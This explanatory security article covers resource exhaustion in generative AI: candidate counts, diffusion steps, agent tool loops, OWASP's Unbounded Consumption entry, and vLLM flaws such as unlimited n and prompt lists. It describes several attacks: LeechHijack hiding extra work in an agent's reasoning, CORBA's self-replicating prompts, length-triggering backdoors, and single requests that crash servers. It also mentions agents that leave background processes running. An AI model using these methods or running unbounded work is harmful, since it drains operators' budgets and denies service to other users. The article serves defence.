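# Resource exhaustion in generative AI systems: candidate counts, sampling steps, tool loops and long outputs

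## How can one request to a generative system become very expensive?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, video, audio or computer code on request. Every output takes computation, usually on specialised processors called accelerators. The amount varies enormously between requests. Resource exhaustion occurs when the computation exceeds what somebody can supply or afford. Either the service slows down or fails for other people, or it keeps running and the bill grows. This can be caused by an attacker, a programming mistake, or a model that keeps writing after it has finished the task.

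A web server does about the same work each time it sends out the same page, but a generative system has no typical amount of work per request. One caller might ask for a yes or no and the next for eighty drafts of a long report, both through the same interface. Most of the difference comes from four quantities: how many candidates the caller requests, how many sampling steps the system runs, how many tools it calls and how long the output is.

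### Where the work comes from

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore takes roughly 1,000 runs, one after another. Providers usually bill by the token, so a longer reply generally takes more computation and costs more.

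This procedure does not fix the length of the reply in advance. Generation stops when the software picks the end marker, a special token in the vocabulary that means the reply is over, or when it reaches the output cap, the maximum number of tokens that one generation may produce. When the end marker comes depends on the model and the text it has processed. The cap is a number set in the program, so an operator can rely on it.

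Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens while they work towards an answer. Providers often bill for these tokens without showing them in full, so even a one-word answer can be expensive.

A caller who wants to compare several outputs for the same input, or pick the best, can get them in one request by setting the candidate count, often a parameter named n. The software can process the prompt once and share the result among the candidates, but it has to generate each candidate separately, so the computation needed to generate them grows in proportion to n.

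Diffusion models, which make most synthetic images and video, learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and runs the model repeatedly, removing a little more noise each time, until an image remains. Each run is called a sampling step. Some diffusion models produce text in a similar way. The caller or the software normally sets the number of steps in advance, so the amount of computation is easier to predict than the length of a written reply. Doubling the steps roughly doubles the computation, and requesting more or larger images multiplies it further.

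The last of the four quantities, the number of tool calls, applies to agents. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. In the agent loop, the model writes a request for a tool, and the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then either calls another tool or stops, so a single user message can trigger many generations. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that one request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, including extended reasoning, repeated calls to the model, queries to outside services, code execution and retries of failed steps.

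The number of tokens read in a tool loop grows faster than the number of turns, because the model usually rereads the whole history on every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 100,000 tokens on the fiftieth turn and 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million, over all fifty. Over a hundred turns it reads 10.1 million, nearly four times as many for twice the turns. Software that stores the processed history reduces the computation needed for rereading but doesn't eliminate it.

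### The quantities multiply

For text, the basic sum is:

output tokens = prompts × candidates × tokens per output

It includes prompts because some interfaces accept a list of prompts in one request. The table shows an ordinary request first, then the same request with each quantity raised alone, and then with all three raised together.

| Request | Prompts | Candidates per prompt | Tokens per output | Output tokens | Cost at $10 per million |
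|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $0.01 |
| More prompts | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | $0.10 |
| More candidates | 1 | 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | $0.08 |
| Longer outputs | 1 | 1 | 16,000 | 16,000 | $0.16 |
| All three | 10 | 8 | 16,000 | 1,280,000 | $12.80 |

The $10 is a round number, not any particular provider's price. Prices differ between models and change often, but the cost of a request is proportional to the price, so at $25 per million output tokens the last request would cost $32. These figures exclude the charges for reading the prompts.

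The three middle requests cost only ten, eight and sixteen cents. The last row costs 1,280 times as much as the first, although none of its three settings is higher than in the rows above it. A program that checks each setting against its own maximum, and accepts the three middle requests, will also accept the last one. To catch it, the program has to check the product of the settings. An aggregate budget does this by placing one limit on the total work that a request, task or account may cause. Even small costs add up when someone automates the requests. At this price, a thousand ordinary requests cost $10, and a thousand of the large ones cost $12,800.

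The figure of 1.28 million tokens is a maximum, since it assumes that all eighty outputs run to 16,000 tokens, and any reply that reaches its end marker sooner uses fewer. An amplification factor compares resource use under attack or malfunction with resource use for the same task in normal operation. The figure of 1,280 is not an amplification factor, because a customer who wants eighty long documents is making a large request in normal operation. If a question that normally takes 1,000 tokens takes 16,000 because somebody has tampered with the input, the amplification factor is 16.

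An agent also multiplies the compute by the number of times its loop calls the model. For images, the total compute is the number of images times the steps per image times the compute per step.

### Losing the service and losing the money

Excess work can cause denial of service, where the system becomes slow or unavailable to legitimate users, or denial of wallet, where the service stays up but the victim's usage charges climb. The same request can cause either, depending on whether the victim runs out of capacity or money first.

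When the number of accelerators is fixed, capacity runs out first. A long generation occupies accelerators for longer and fills their memory with its KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for each token, so other people's requests have to wait. If the provider has plenty of machines and charges by usage, the customer's money runs out before the capacity does. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, describes denial of wallet as an attack that runs up the bill by starting a high volume of operations on cloud services that charge per use.

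Who pays depends on the contract. Under metered billing, the account holder pays for every token, whoever caused it. The account holder is often a company that has built an application on another firm's model, so it pays for prompts written by strangers. A thief with the company's access credentials can run up the same charges without using the application, which security firms call LLMjacking. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning about it from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The figure in the headline is the top of the range, not a typical loss.

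With a subscription, the customer pays a fixed fee and the provider bears the cost of heavy use, up to the plan's allowance. After that, the customer waits for the allowance to renew or pays extra. An attacker who uses up a customer's allowance can therefore cut off their service without adding to their bill.

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines pays no charge per token. It has already paid for the hardware, so excess work mostly causes queues and uses some extra electricity. If the organisation instead rents machines in the cloud and lets software add more when demand rises, the queues stay short but the rental bill goes up.

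Spending limits shift the harm in a similar way. When an account reaches a hard limit, the charges stop, but so does the service for every legitimate user of that account. If one user can exhaust a shared limit, it turns a denial of wallet into a denial of service. Separate budgets for each user avoid most of this, as long as an attacker can't easily open new accounts.

### Four sources of excess

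The simplest source of very expensive requests is a hostile user. The scenarios in the 2025 OWASP entry include very large inputs, floods of repeated requests, and inputs crafted to trigger the most expensive processing. Such attacks don't always take skill. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* points to a case on social media in which the prompt told the model to use a minimum number of tokens in its response. If the application's owner pays for the output and has set no cap, such an instruction costs the sender almost nothing.

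Hostile content is harder to trace, because the user may be innocent. An agent reads web pages, documents and tool results, any of which can contain text that sets off more work. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes two attacks on agents. LeechHijack inserts extra work for the attacker into an agent's reasoning while the visible output still looks normal. CORBA spreads self-replicating prompts through a group of agents, which then keep one another busy. Attackers can also plant a trigger in a model during training that later makes its outputs or reasoning much longer.

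A request can also exhaust resources through a software flaw, without any cleverly written text. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of programming mistakes, calls the relevant weakness CWE-770, allocation of resources without limits or throttling. A program with this weakness sets aside memory, files or other resources on request without restricting their number or size. The weakness long predates generative AI. CVE Find's *CWE-770 Detail* includes two cases from 2009. In one, a language interpreter put no limit on the temporary files it created for a message with many parts. In the other, a large number in a length field made a program allocate a large amount of memory. A candidate count can cause the same problem as that length field, and vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, has had flaws of this kind.

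CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption, is broader than CWE-770 and covers any failure to control the allocation and maintenance of a limited resource. CIRCL's *CWE-400 Uncontrolled Resource Consumption* counts 6,431 vulnerabilities that refer to it and marks the class as "Discouraged". CWE-770 is more useful to someone fixing a fault because it means that a limit is missing.

Finally, a model may fail to stop even when nobody has tried to keep it running. Zhang and colleagues note that reasoning models may write long and repetitive reasoning for a sum as simple as 2 + 3. A model can also get stuck in a loop, because once it starts repeating itself, the same words quickly become more likely to recur and the end marker becomes less and less likely. Similarly, agents can start background processes that have no clear condition for ending and continue to use the server.

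Zhang and colleagues classify excess output by how it behaves, whether it comes from an attack or an accident. In what they call overthinking, the model stays on task and stops normally but writes far more than is useful. In unbounded drift, the model leaves the task or no longer stops normally, and its output may loop or continue indefinitely. Drift tends to reach the output cap, where operators can easily spot it, but overthinking can end well below the cap and look like a thorough answer.

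Heavy use by ordinary people can have much the same effect as an attack. The survey gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model launched in January 2025. It says the service was disrupted because many users arrived at once and the model's reasoning took more computation than anyone had allowed for. The survey bases this on a post on a cryptocurrency exchange's social site, which is weak evidence for the explanation, although the mechanism is plausible.

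Cohen points out that in all of these cases an attacker and an agent stuck in a loop do the same damage. Both use up budgets and quotas and worsen service for everyone else. A limit on steps or spending works even when no one knows the cause. The cause matters afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to close an account, remove a tool, patch the software or change the model.

### From "Model Denial of Service" to "Unbounded Consumption"

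OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose "Top 10" lists many companies use to decide which security problems to tackle first. Its first list for applications of large language models, the 2023–24 edition, had separate entries for Model Denial of Service and Model Theft. SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions* reports that the 2025 edition merged both into other categories. One of the new categories was Unbounded Consumption, in tenth place, which Tenable describes as an expansion of the old denial-of-service guidance to include denial of wallet.

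In OWASP's 2025 wording, the weakness exists when an application "allows users to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one use of the model to produce an output. This includes model theft because a common way to copy a model is to send it a huge number of queries and train another model on the answers. Anyone who can query without limit can exhaust the service, run up the bill or collect the data to train a copy.

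Merging them makes sense as a statement about causes, but the merged category is an awkward measure of resource exhaustion. Some of the remedies in the 2025 entry, such as quotas, timeouts and a limit on queued actions, deal with excess work directly. Others, such as watermarking outputs or hiding token probabilities, protect against copying and don't reduce computation.

The 2026 edition came out in early August and moved the category from tenth to sixth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the document at length, OWASP also rewrote the entry to focus on how attackers can set off "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves" through crafted prompts, stolen credentials or manipulated workflows. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) names three developments behind this: reasoning models, requests that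 include images or other media, and agents that turn one request into several operations. According to Eric's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026), a Taiwanese blogger's reading of the text, OWASP also names the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, as one way a single request grows into a chain of others.

OWASP's 2025 entry recommended limiting the number of requests from one source. In 2026 OWASP still recommends such quotas but no longer treats them as enough, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. It now also recommends cost controls that count tokens, hard caps on spending, and circuit breakers, which halt an agent that loops or recurses too deeply. The table above shows why limiting requests is not enough. A limit of 100 requests a minute allows 100,000 output tokens a minute if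 the requests are ordinary, and on paper 128 million if they are all like the last row.

It is less clear what evidence moved the category up. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, according to ReversingLabs, the project leaders also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of those incidents had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote received three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. The leaders reasoned that one noisy year of data should not override the vote, but that a quarter was enough to move an entry when the vote and the data differed widely.

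Published accounts disagree about whether practitioners' votes or incident data moved Unbounded Consumption up four places. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes the rise to practitioner weighting, at a time when companies could see the cost on their invoices. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* says the incident data moved the category higher than the vote alone would have. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's reason was the resources and costs that the problem demands, which is consistent with either explanation. OWASP's (2026) announcement says only that the project tested expert opinion against thousands of incidents, and does not mention this category.

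Mend.io's version seems more likely, because Invicti names two risks where the vote and the incident record differed sharply, prompt injection and misinformation, and Unbounded Consumption is not one of them. Invicti, ReversingLabs, Mend.io and Citadelo all report figures for the incident collection, but none gives the number of incidents that involved unbounded consumption. The move to sixth place is therefore good evidence that practitioners worry more about these costs than they did, but weak evidence about how often the problem occurs. Public vulnerability databases are a poor place to look for it because they record faults in software products, and a company whose own agent ran all weekend and spent the month's budget has little reason to file a report there.

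## How can a request ask for too many candidates?

Public vulnerability databases are a good source on missing limits on the number of outputs per request, though they contain little about runaway bills. vLLM has had several such faults since 2024, and the records are detailed enough to show what happened inside the program.

### Why callers want several outputs

A model usually produces a different answer each time it processes the same prompt, because the serving software picks tokens partly at random. A programmer can therefore request ten versions of a function, run the tests on all of them and keep one that passes. For a maths problem with a short answer, an application can request twenty solutions and take the most common result, since wrong results tend to differ from one another. Someone writing a headline may just want eight to choose from.

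Requesting multiple candidates doesn't work with greedy sampling, which always picks the most likely token, because every candidate would be the same. vLLM rejects requests that combine greedy sampling with an n above 1.

Candidates in the same request can share the work of processing the prompt. Suppose a caller wants eight summaries of 500 tokens each from a 10,000-token document. With eight separate requests and nothing stored between them, the model processes 80,000 input tokens and generates 4,000. With one request and n = 8, it can process the document's 10,000 tokens just once, but it still generates 4,000. Each summary also needs its own space in the KV cache from the point where the summaries begin to differ.

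The saving is therefore large when the prompt is long and the outputs are short, and it almost disappears when a short prompt leads to long outputs. The output cap doesn't help much either, because vLLM applies it to each output separately, so raising n raises the maximum for the whole request.

### How one number could crash a server

In April 2026 the vLLM project disclosed a flaw in how it handled n. The flaw, listed as CVE-2026-34756 in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws, affected every version from 0.1.0 up to, but not including, 0.19.0. GCVE's *GHSA-3MWP-WVH9-7528* (2026) reproduces the project's advisory, including the faulty code.

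The server's definition of a valid request required n to be a whole number but set no maximum. A later check rejected any n below 1 but had no upper limit either. A programmer thinks to exclude a request for zero outputs because it makes no sense, but can easily overlook the need for a maximum because a request for five million is well formed.

The server then passed the request to the engine, the part of vLLM that organises the model's work. The engine treats each candidate as a separate request. It ran a loop n times, and on every pass except the last it copied the original request, gave the copy its own identifier and settings, and submitted it. This takes almost no time for n = 8, but when n is in the millions, the loop runs for a very long time and creates millions of objects.

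This copying loop ran on the thread that also handled other users' connections. Python servers of this type use an event loop, in which a single thread switches between many tasks, and each task must yield quickly so that the others can run. The copying loop didn't yield, so the server stopped responding to other users and to liveness probes, the regular checks that other software uses to see whether a program is still working.

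Meanwhile the copies filled the machine's main memory. According to the advisory, memory use grew by gigabytes per second until the operating system killed vLLM to protect the rest of the machine. The advisory doesn't include the value of n, the hardware or any timings, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the speed.

All of this happened before the request reached the model's queue, so the attack didn't need a clever prompt or a long answer. A limit on output tokens would not have stopped it, because the server could crash before the model wrote any. A limit on requests per minute would not have stopped it either, because one request was enough.

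### Who could send the request

The advisory's title includes the word "unauthenticated", meaning that an attacker needs no account or password. But MITRE's *CVE-2026-34756* (2026), the official catalogue record, lists the privileges required as "low", which normally means an ordinary user's account. The flaw's severity score, 6.5 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale, reflects that rating.

The record doesn't explain the mismatch, but it probably comes from differences in how people run vLLM. An operator can choose whether to require an API key, a secret string that identifies the caller. If no key is required, anybody who can reach the server can send the request, so "unauthenticated" is right. If the operator does require a key, the attacker needs one for the main text-generation addresses, but any customer of a commercial service has one, which fits "low".

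A server that requires a key may still accept some requests without one. According to vLLM's documentation page *Security*, the key protects only certain addresses on the server. One of the unprotected addresses, intended for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker, gives access to the same text-generation functions. An operator whose server is reachable from outside should therefore assume that an attacker needs no key, unless a proxy blocks the unprotected addresses.

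The choice affects how urgent the flaw looks. Changing only "low" to "none" raises the CVSS score from 6.5 to 7.5, which moves the flaw from medium to high severity. A company that hurries only for high-severity flaws could have left this one in place for weeks. The score also had little independent review at first. GitHub, which published the advisory, assigned the score, and NVD's *CVE-2026-34756 Detail* (2026), the US government's listing, had no CVSS 4.0 assessment of its own. Red Hat, which includes vLLM in several products, also used 6.5 but rated the flaw "Important" on its own scale.

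Red Hat offered no workaround that met its standards for ease of use and stability, so its customers needed the update. An operator who runs vLLM inside a packaged product has to check for updates to that product, because upgrading a separate copy of vLLM doesn't change the packaged one. On 7 April, the day after the record came out, the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none", but that entry doesn't show whether anyone used the flaw later.

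### What the new ceiling allows

Since the fix, vLLM has limited n to 16,384 by default, and the operator can change this limit with the VLLM_MAX_N_SEQUENCES setting. The server rejects requests with a higher n before they reach the engine, so the copying loop can no longer run millions of times. For public servers, the documentation suggests a limit suited to the workload, such as 64 or 128.

The difference between the default and these suggestions is very large when outputs are long. The table uses an output cap of 4,096 tokens. Its last column also uses an illustrative server speed of 5,000 tokens a second across all requests.

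| Maximum n | Most output tokens from one prompt | Time to write them |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (default) | 67,108,864 | about 3 hours 44 minutes |
| 128 | 524,288 | about 1 minute 45 seconds |
| 64 | 262,144 | about 52 seconds |

At the earlier example price of $10 per million output tokens, one prompt could cost up to $671 under the default, compared with $2.62 at n = 64. Most real answers would end before the cap, but a caller may be able to force them to reach it by using a vLLM setting that continues generation past the end marker.

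The default seems intended to prevent the crash, not to limit the compute a request uses. It may also need to be high because researchers sometimes draw thousands of samples for a single problem. Hardly any public chatbot needs that many, and an application that only shows one answer can refuse any n above 1 without its users noticing.

A limit on n also does little to limit total output unless length is limited too. In vLLM's text-completion interface, each output is capped at 16 tokens if the caller doesn't set a cap. At that length, 16,384 candidates come to 262,144 tokens, the same total as 64 candidates of 4,096 tokens each.

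Even 64 may be too many when combined with other settings. In *vllm-project vllm 0.19.0 Denial of Service*, Zyz3366 (2026) tested version 0.19.0, which fixed the crash, using modest values of n with logprobs, an option that returns the probabilities of the most likely alternatives for each token. On one H100, a common Nvidia accelerator, a request with n = 16 and 20 logprobs raised another user's wait for a first token from about 13 milliseconds to about 18 seconds. With n = 8, the wait was 76 to 423 times as long as normal.

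One reporter took these measurements on one machine, and other hardware may behave differently. But the effect is large, and even a much smaller one would matter. Zyz3366 attributes it to the engine's scheduling and extra processing on the host machine, as well as the size of the request. The server stayed up throughout, so a check that tests only whether it is running would not have detected the problem.

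The report became CVE-2026-9540 in May 2026. Miggo's *CVE-2026-9540*, a security vendor's analysis, describes a proposed fix that estimates the resources each request's logprobs will use. The scheduler would then stop adding requests to a batch once their combined estimate reached a limit. OSV's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026), last modified in July, still listed the fix as awaiting acceptance.

### Candidates the caller never sees

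Some interfaces have a second parameter, best_of, which sets how many outputs the server generates, while n sets only how many it returns. OpenVINO's *OpenAI API completions endpoint*, the documentation for Intel's model server, describes this arrangement. If a caller sets best_of to 20 and n to 1, the server generates twenty texts, returns one and discards the rest. A program that checks only n would accept this request, and an operator who estimates usage from the returned text would underestimate it by a factor of about twenty.

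OpenVINO uses the same parameter to set the width of a beam search, in which the server extends several partial texts in parallel. After each token, the server scores the possible continuations and keeps the most probable ones, up to the chosen width. With a width of 20, it extends up to 20 partial texts at once, even if the caller wants only the highest-scoring one.

vLLM had trouble with best_of well before the flaw in n came to light. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8939* describes how a large value could use up the server's resources and make it unresponsive. Red Hat rated that flaw as moderate, partly because an attacker could exploit it only if the operator had made the interface reachable from other machines. That is reasonable for a developer's laptop, but a public service has to be reachable.

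According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2025* (2026), the best_of flaw affected vLLM versions up to 0.5.0.post1. Most of those versions also had the unlimited n, which remained until 0.19.0. The two parameters do nearly the same job, so a review of similar fields after the first report could have caught the second flaw. Current versions have no best_of sampling parameter, and they apply the same check to n and the beam width.

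Other software sets much lower limits. Docs.rs' *openai-protocol 1.7.0* shows the source code of a library for programs that use OpenAI's request format. The library rejects best_of values above 20, but a hosted service that accepts the same format may set a higher or lower limit.

### A long list of prompts does the same thing

Even with n limited, a caller could create a huge number of outputs by sending a huge number of prompts in one request. vLLM's text-completion interface accepts either one prompt or a list of them, so a user can request fifty product descriptions at once. Until recently, vLLM did not limit the length of the list.

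According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3704* (2026), the server prepared every prompt in the list for the model, created a separate engine request for each, and reserved a place for each result in the response. The attacker could leave n at 1 and limit every output to a single token, so every setting that the server checked had an ordinary value. With tens or hundreds of thousands of very short prompts, the server still had to prepare and schedule that many small jobs and collect their results.

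According to the advisory, such a request can starve or disrupt other users of the same server, but the advisory does not claim that it crashes the server. It assumes that the attacker has access to the interface and describes the attacker as an authenticated client. This description matches the low privileges in the severity score, unlike the one in the advisory on n. The score is again 6.5.

The same record is inconsistent about the fix. Its text gives the affected versions as 0.19.0 to 0.24.0 and the patched version as unknown. Its database fields also list 0.25.0 and 0.25.1 as affected, and give 0.26.0 as fixed. The text probably predates the fix, since the latest release it mentions is from June 2026 and the record appeared in August. MITRE's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026), the official record of the same flaw, also gives 0.26.0 as the fixed version, so operators should upgrade to at least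 that version.

The first affected version is also uncertain. The advisory's author confirmed the flaw in the code from 0.19.0 onwards, but vLLM's documentation for 0.16.0 already shows a prompt field that accepts lists, with no limit on their length, so versions before 0.19.0 may have the same flaw. This changes little in practice, because anyone running those versions needs to upgrade anyway to fix the flaw in n.

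Anyone searching the databases for flaws of this kind could easily miss one, because similar flaws are filed under different classes. The flaws in n and the prompt list both come from a missing maximum, but the record for n uses CWE-770, the class for a missing limit, and the record for the prompt list uses the vaguer CWE-400. Red Hat files the flaw in n under a third class, for failing to check a quantity that the user supplies.

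### Why the fixes kept missing the next field

vLLM also has an interface that accepts a batch of chat conversations in one request, and it too lacked a limit on their number. OSV's record on the prompt list mentions this flaw under the identifier GHSA-83mh-6mwq-3hg9. The proposed code change for it added a maximum for conversations but didn't touch the code for lists of prompts, where the same maximum was missing.

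A related flaw affected two addresses that turn token numbers back into readable text. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* (2026) reports that callers could supply their own lists of results, which the server converted before applying any of its size limits. The model doesn't need to generate anything for this, so the load falls on the server's processor and memory. vLLM version 0.26.0 fixed the flaw. vLLM's ordinary server leaves these addresses off unless the operator enables them, so fewer installations were at risk than with the flaw in n.

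Each of these fields needs its own maximum, which the server must check before it copies or prepares anything. In the copying loop, a later check would have been too late. Even with separate maximums, the total can be very large because the limits multiply. Allowing 64 candidates per prompt and 1,000 prompts per request permits 64,000 outputs, or 262 million tokens at 4,096 tokens each. The advisory on prompt lists therefore calls for a limit on the total number of engine requests as well as a limit on the list.

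That total has to count outputs as well as tokens. A hundred thousand outputs of one token each contain about as many tokens as 24 outputs of 4,096, so a token budget that allows the 24 long outputs will also allow the hundred thousand short ones. The two requests are very different for the server, because it has to create, schedule and track every output separately, however short it is.

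## What do sampling steps cost in image, video and text diffusion?

Image generators have candidate counts too, and a request for eight pictures takes about eight times the work of a request for one. But a single picture can also be expensive, because many interfaces let the caller choose how many sampling steps the model runs to produce it. For a diffusion model, the computation is roughly:

computation = images × steps × network passes per step × computation per pass

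A network pass is one run of the model on the current noisy image. In the simplest case, each step takes one pass. *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories* (2026) describes such a step. The network computes how to remove some of the noise, and the sampler, the software that moves the image from one noise level to the next, applies the change and adds a little fresh noise. The formula leaves out work done only once per image, such as processing the prompt and turning the finished result into pixels.

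### What makes a step more expensive

Many image generators use classifier-free guidance, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the software runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The guidance scale, w, pushes the picture further towards the prompt when it is above 1. Turning guidance on doubles the number of network passes, but raising w from 4 to 12 adds none. When w is 1, the prediction made without the prompt cancels out, so the software can skip the pass that produces it. Some samplers also run the network more than once per step to choose a more accurate direction. A limit on network passes accounts for all of these differences, which a limit on steps would miss.

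Each pass takes more computation at higher resolution. Many current models divide the picture into patches and use attention, which compares every patch with every other. Doubling both the width and the height gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as many comparisons. Computation in other parts of the network grows only about fourfold, so the whole pass takes between four and sixteen times as much.

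Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* that the attention work across a whole video clip grows with the square of the total number of patches in all its frames. Doubling the clip's length therefore quadruples that work. They report that large video models can take minutes per clip even on data-centre hardware.

Resolution is not a reliable measure of compute across models, though. *Sphere Encoder 2* (Yue, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast image generator of the same name. It divides 256 × 256 and 512 × 512 pixel images into the same number of patches by using larger patches for the larger images, so a pass takes about the same compute at both sizes.

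The table shows how the first three quantities in the formula combine at a fixed resolution.

| Request | Images | Steps | Passes per step | Network passes | Relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 30 | 2 | 60 | 1 |
| More images | 8 | 30 | 2 | 480 | 8 |
| More steps | 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 33 |
| Both | 8 | 1,000 | 2 | 16,000 | 267 |
| Few-step model | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.07 |

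If the caller also doubles the width and height, and the patch size stays the same, the fourth request takes more than 1,000 times as much computation as the first. As with candidates and output length, a server that checks each field separately can still accept a request with a very large total computation.

Image generation time rises almost linearly with the number of sampling steps. *FARE* (2026), a paper on detecting bait-and-switch image generators, measured the same model at three step counts. An image took 1.311 seconds at 20 steps, 0.701 at 10 and 0.384 at 5. That is about 0.06 seconds per step, plus a fixed overhead of less than 0.1 seconds. At that rate, a 1,000-step image would take about a minute. Estimated energy use also fell, from 354.9 joules at 20 steps to 111.4 at 5.

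Peak memory was 3.10 GiB in all three runs. Extra steps occupy the accelerator for longer but don't need more memory, because each step replaces the previous noisy picture. So a memory alarm won't detect a request with far too many steps, and the server probably won't crash, but other users will have to wait. Generating more images at once, or larger ones, takes more memory.

### How much quality extra steps add

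People usually request many steps to get a better picture, and more steps do improve it up to a point. The original method from 2020 used 1,000 steps. According to Mao and colleagues, later samplers reduced this to tens of passes, although ordinary models still produce visibly worse pictures with fewer than ten.

Yue and colleagues report scores for JiT-B, an image diffusion model, at eight step counts. The scores measure how far the generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

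| Steps | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 222.89 |
| 4 | 45.84 |
| 8 | 23.16 |
| 32 | 15.89 |
| 64 | 15.51 |
| 100 | 15.79 |
| 200 | 15.83 |
| 500 | 15.82 |

Nearly all the improvement comes in the first 32 steps. Doubling to 64 improves the score by 0.38, and going from 64 to 500 makes it slightly worse while using almost eight times the computation. A public service running this model could reject requests for more than 64 steps without lowering image quality.

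Not every model levels off this early. *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images* (2026) compares several generators using a stochastic sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step. All but one got worse with each reduction from 250 steps. The exception, InterpTok, scored better at 64 or 32 steps than at 250. A limit of 64 steps would therefore reduce quality for most of these generators.

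An older result supports high step counts less strongly than its scores suggest. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that scores on a similar scale improved from 13.36 to 4.04 when the number of steps rose from 10 to 1,000. These are only the two ends of the range, so most of the gain could have come in the first fifty steps. The paper also shows sample pictures in which extra steps changed only certain local details.

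Some callers have a good reason to request many network passes. *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute* studies how to use a fixed number of passes with a verifier, a program that scores results. A research server may need a higher limit for this kind of work than a website that makes one picture per click.

### Models that need only a few steps

Distillation reduces the number of steps by training a new model, the student, to imitate a slower one, the teacher. In progressive distillation, which Mao and colleagues describe, the student learns to do in one step what the teacher does in two. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round. Eight rounds would reduce 1,024 steps to four.

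Developers can also train a student model to reproduce the guided prediction in one pass per step instead of the teacher's two. A four-step student then uses four passes per image, one-fifteenth of the 60 in the ordinary request above.

Few-step models need a much lower step limit than standard diffusion models. The ones that Yue and colleagues compare do best at four to eight steps. If an operator sets one limit of 50 steps for every model on a server, a caller can make a four-step model do more than twelve times its normal work, probably without getting a better picture. A server that offers both kinds of model needs a separate limit for each.

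### Skipping steps with a cache

A service can also skip steps by reusing work from earlier requests. Sun, Jie and Liu (2025), in *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, rebuilt an Adobe system that does this. The system compares each new prompt with earlier ones. If it finds one similar enough, it loads the partly denoised image from that request and continues from there. The more similar the prompts, the more steps it can skip, up to half.

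In tests of two image models on an H100, skipping three of the 30 steps saved 0.92 seconds with FLUX and 0.48 seconds with Stable Diffusion 3, or about 0.31 and 0.16 seconds per step. At this rate, a 1,000-step image would take about five minutes with FLUX without a cache.

With caching, a request that misses the cache runs the full 30 steps, while the best hit runs 15, so one request can need up to about twice as much computation as another with identical settings. If an operator buys only enough hardware for the average cached request, a run of unusual prompts could overload the service even though each request stays within the limits. Sun and colleagues used the cache to pass hidden messages, recover other users' prompts and put logos into other people's pictures, but they didn't test this kind of overload.

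### When the input affects the number of steps

Most image services fix the step count before denoising begins, so the wording of a prompt can't change it. A prompt for a crowded market takes as many steps as one for a plain blue square.

Denoising can be written as a differential equation that describes how the picture changes as the noise level falls. A solver follows this equation in small steps. An adaptive solver estimates its error at each step and takes smaller steps where the error is large, so difficult inputs need more network passes.

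Neural ODEs are networks that compute their answer by solving a differential equation. *AntiNODE* (Haque, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can craft inputs that make the solver do more work. The paper tested the attack on two datasets with three solvers. Inputs crafted for one solver or network also worked on others, so an attacker may not need access to the target model.

The abstract reports an efficiency decrease of up to 335%, but efficiency can't fall by more than 100%. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as latency 335% higher than for normal inputs, which would be an amplification factor of 4.35.

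This result may not carry over to image generators, which the experiments did not test. The attacker in *AntiNODE* controls the exact input to the solver, but someone who sends a text prompt to an image service usually controls the starting picture only indirectly, because the service supplies the random noise. Image-editing services, where the user uploads a picture, give an attacker more control.

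In diffusion language models, which produce text by a similar process, the input often affects the number of passes. A common type starts with blank positions and fills them in over several rounds. In each round, the model predicts a token for every blank, and a rule determines which predictions to keep. *CAI-DLLM* (2026) notes that the total computation depends on both output length and the number of rounds. It also finds that some tokens settle much earlier than others, so a fixed number of rounds wastes computation on positions that have stopped changing.

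Confidence thresholds avoid some of that waste. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting* (2026) describes a decoder that generates text in blocks of 32 tokens. After each pass, it keeps every prediction whose probability reaches a threshold, set between 0.70 and 0.95 in the experiments. If no prediction qualifies, it keeps the most probable one, so each pass fills at least one position.

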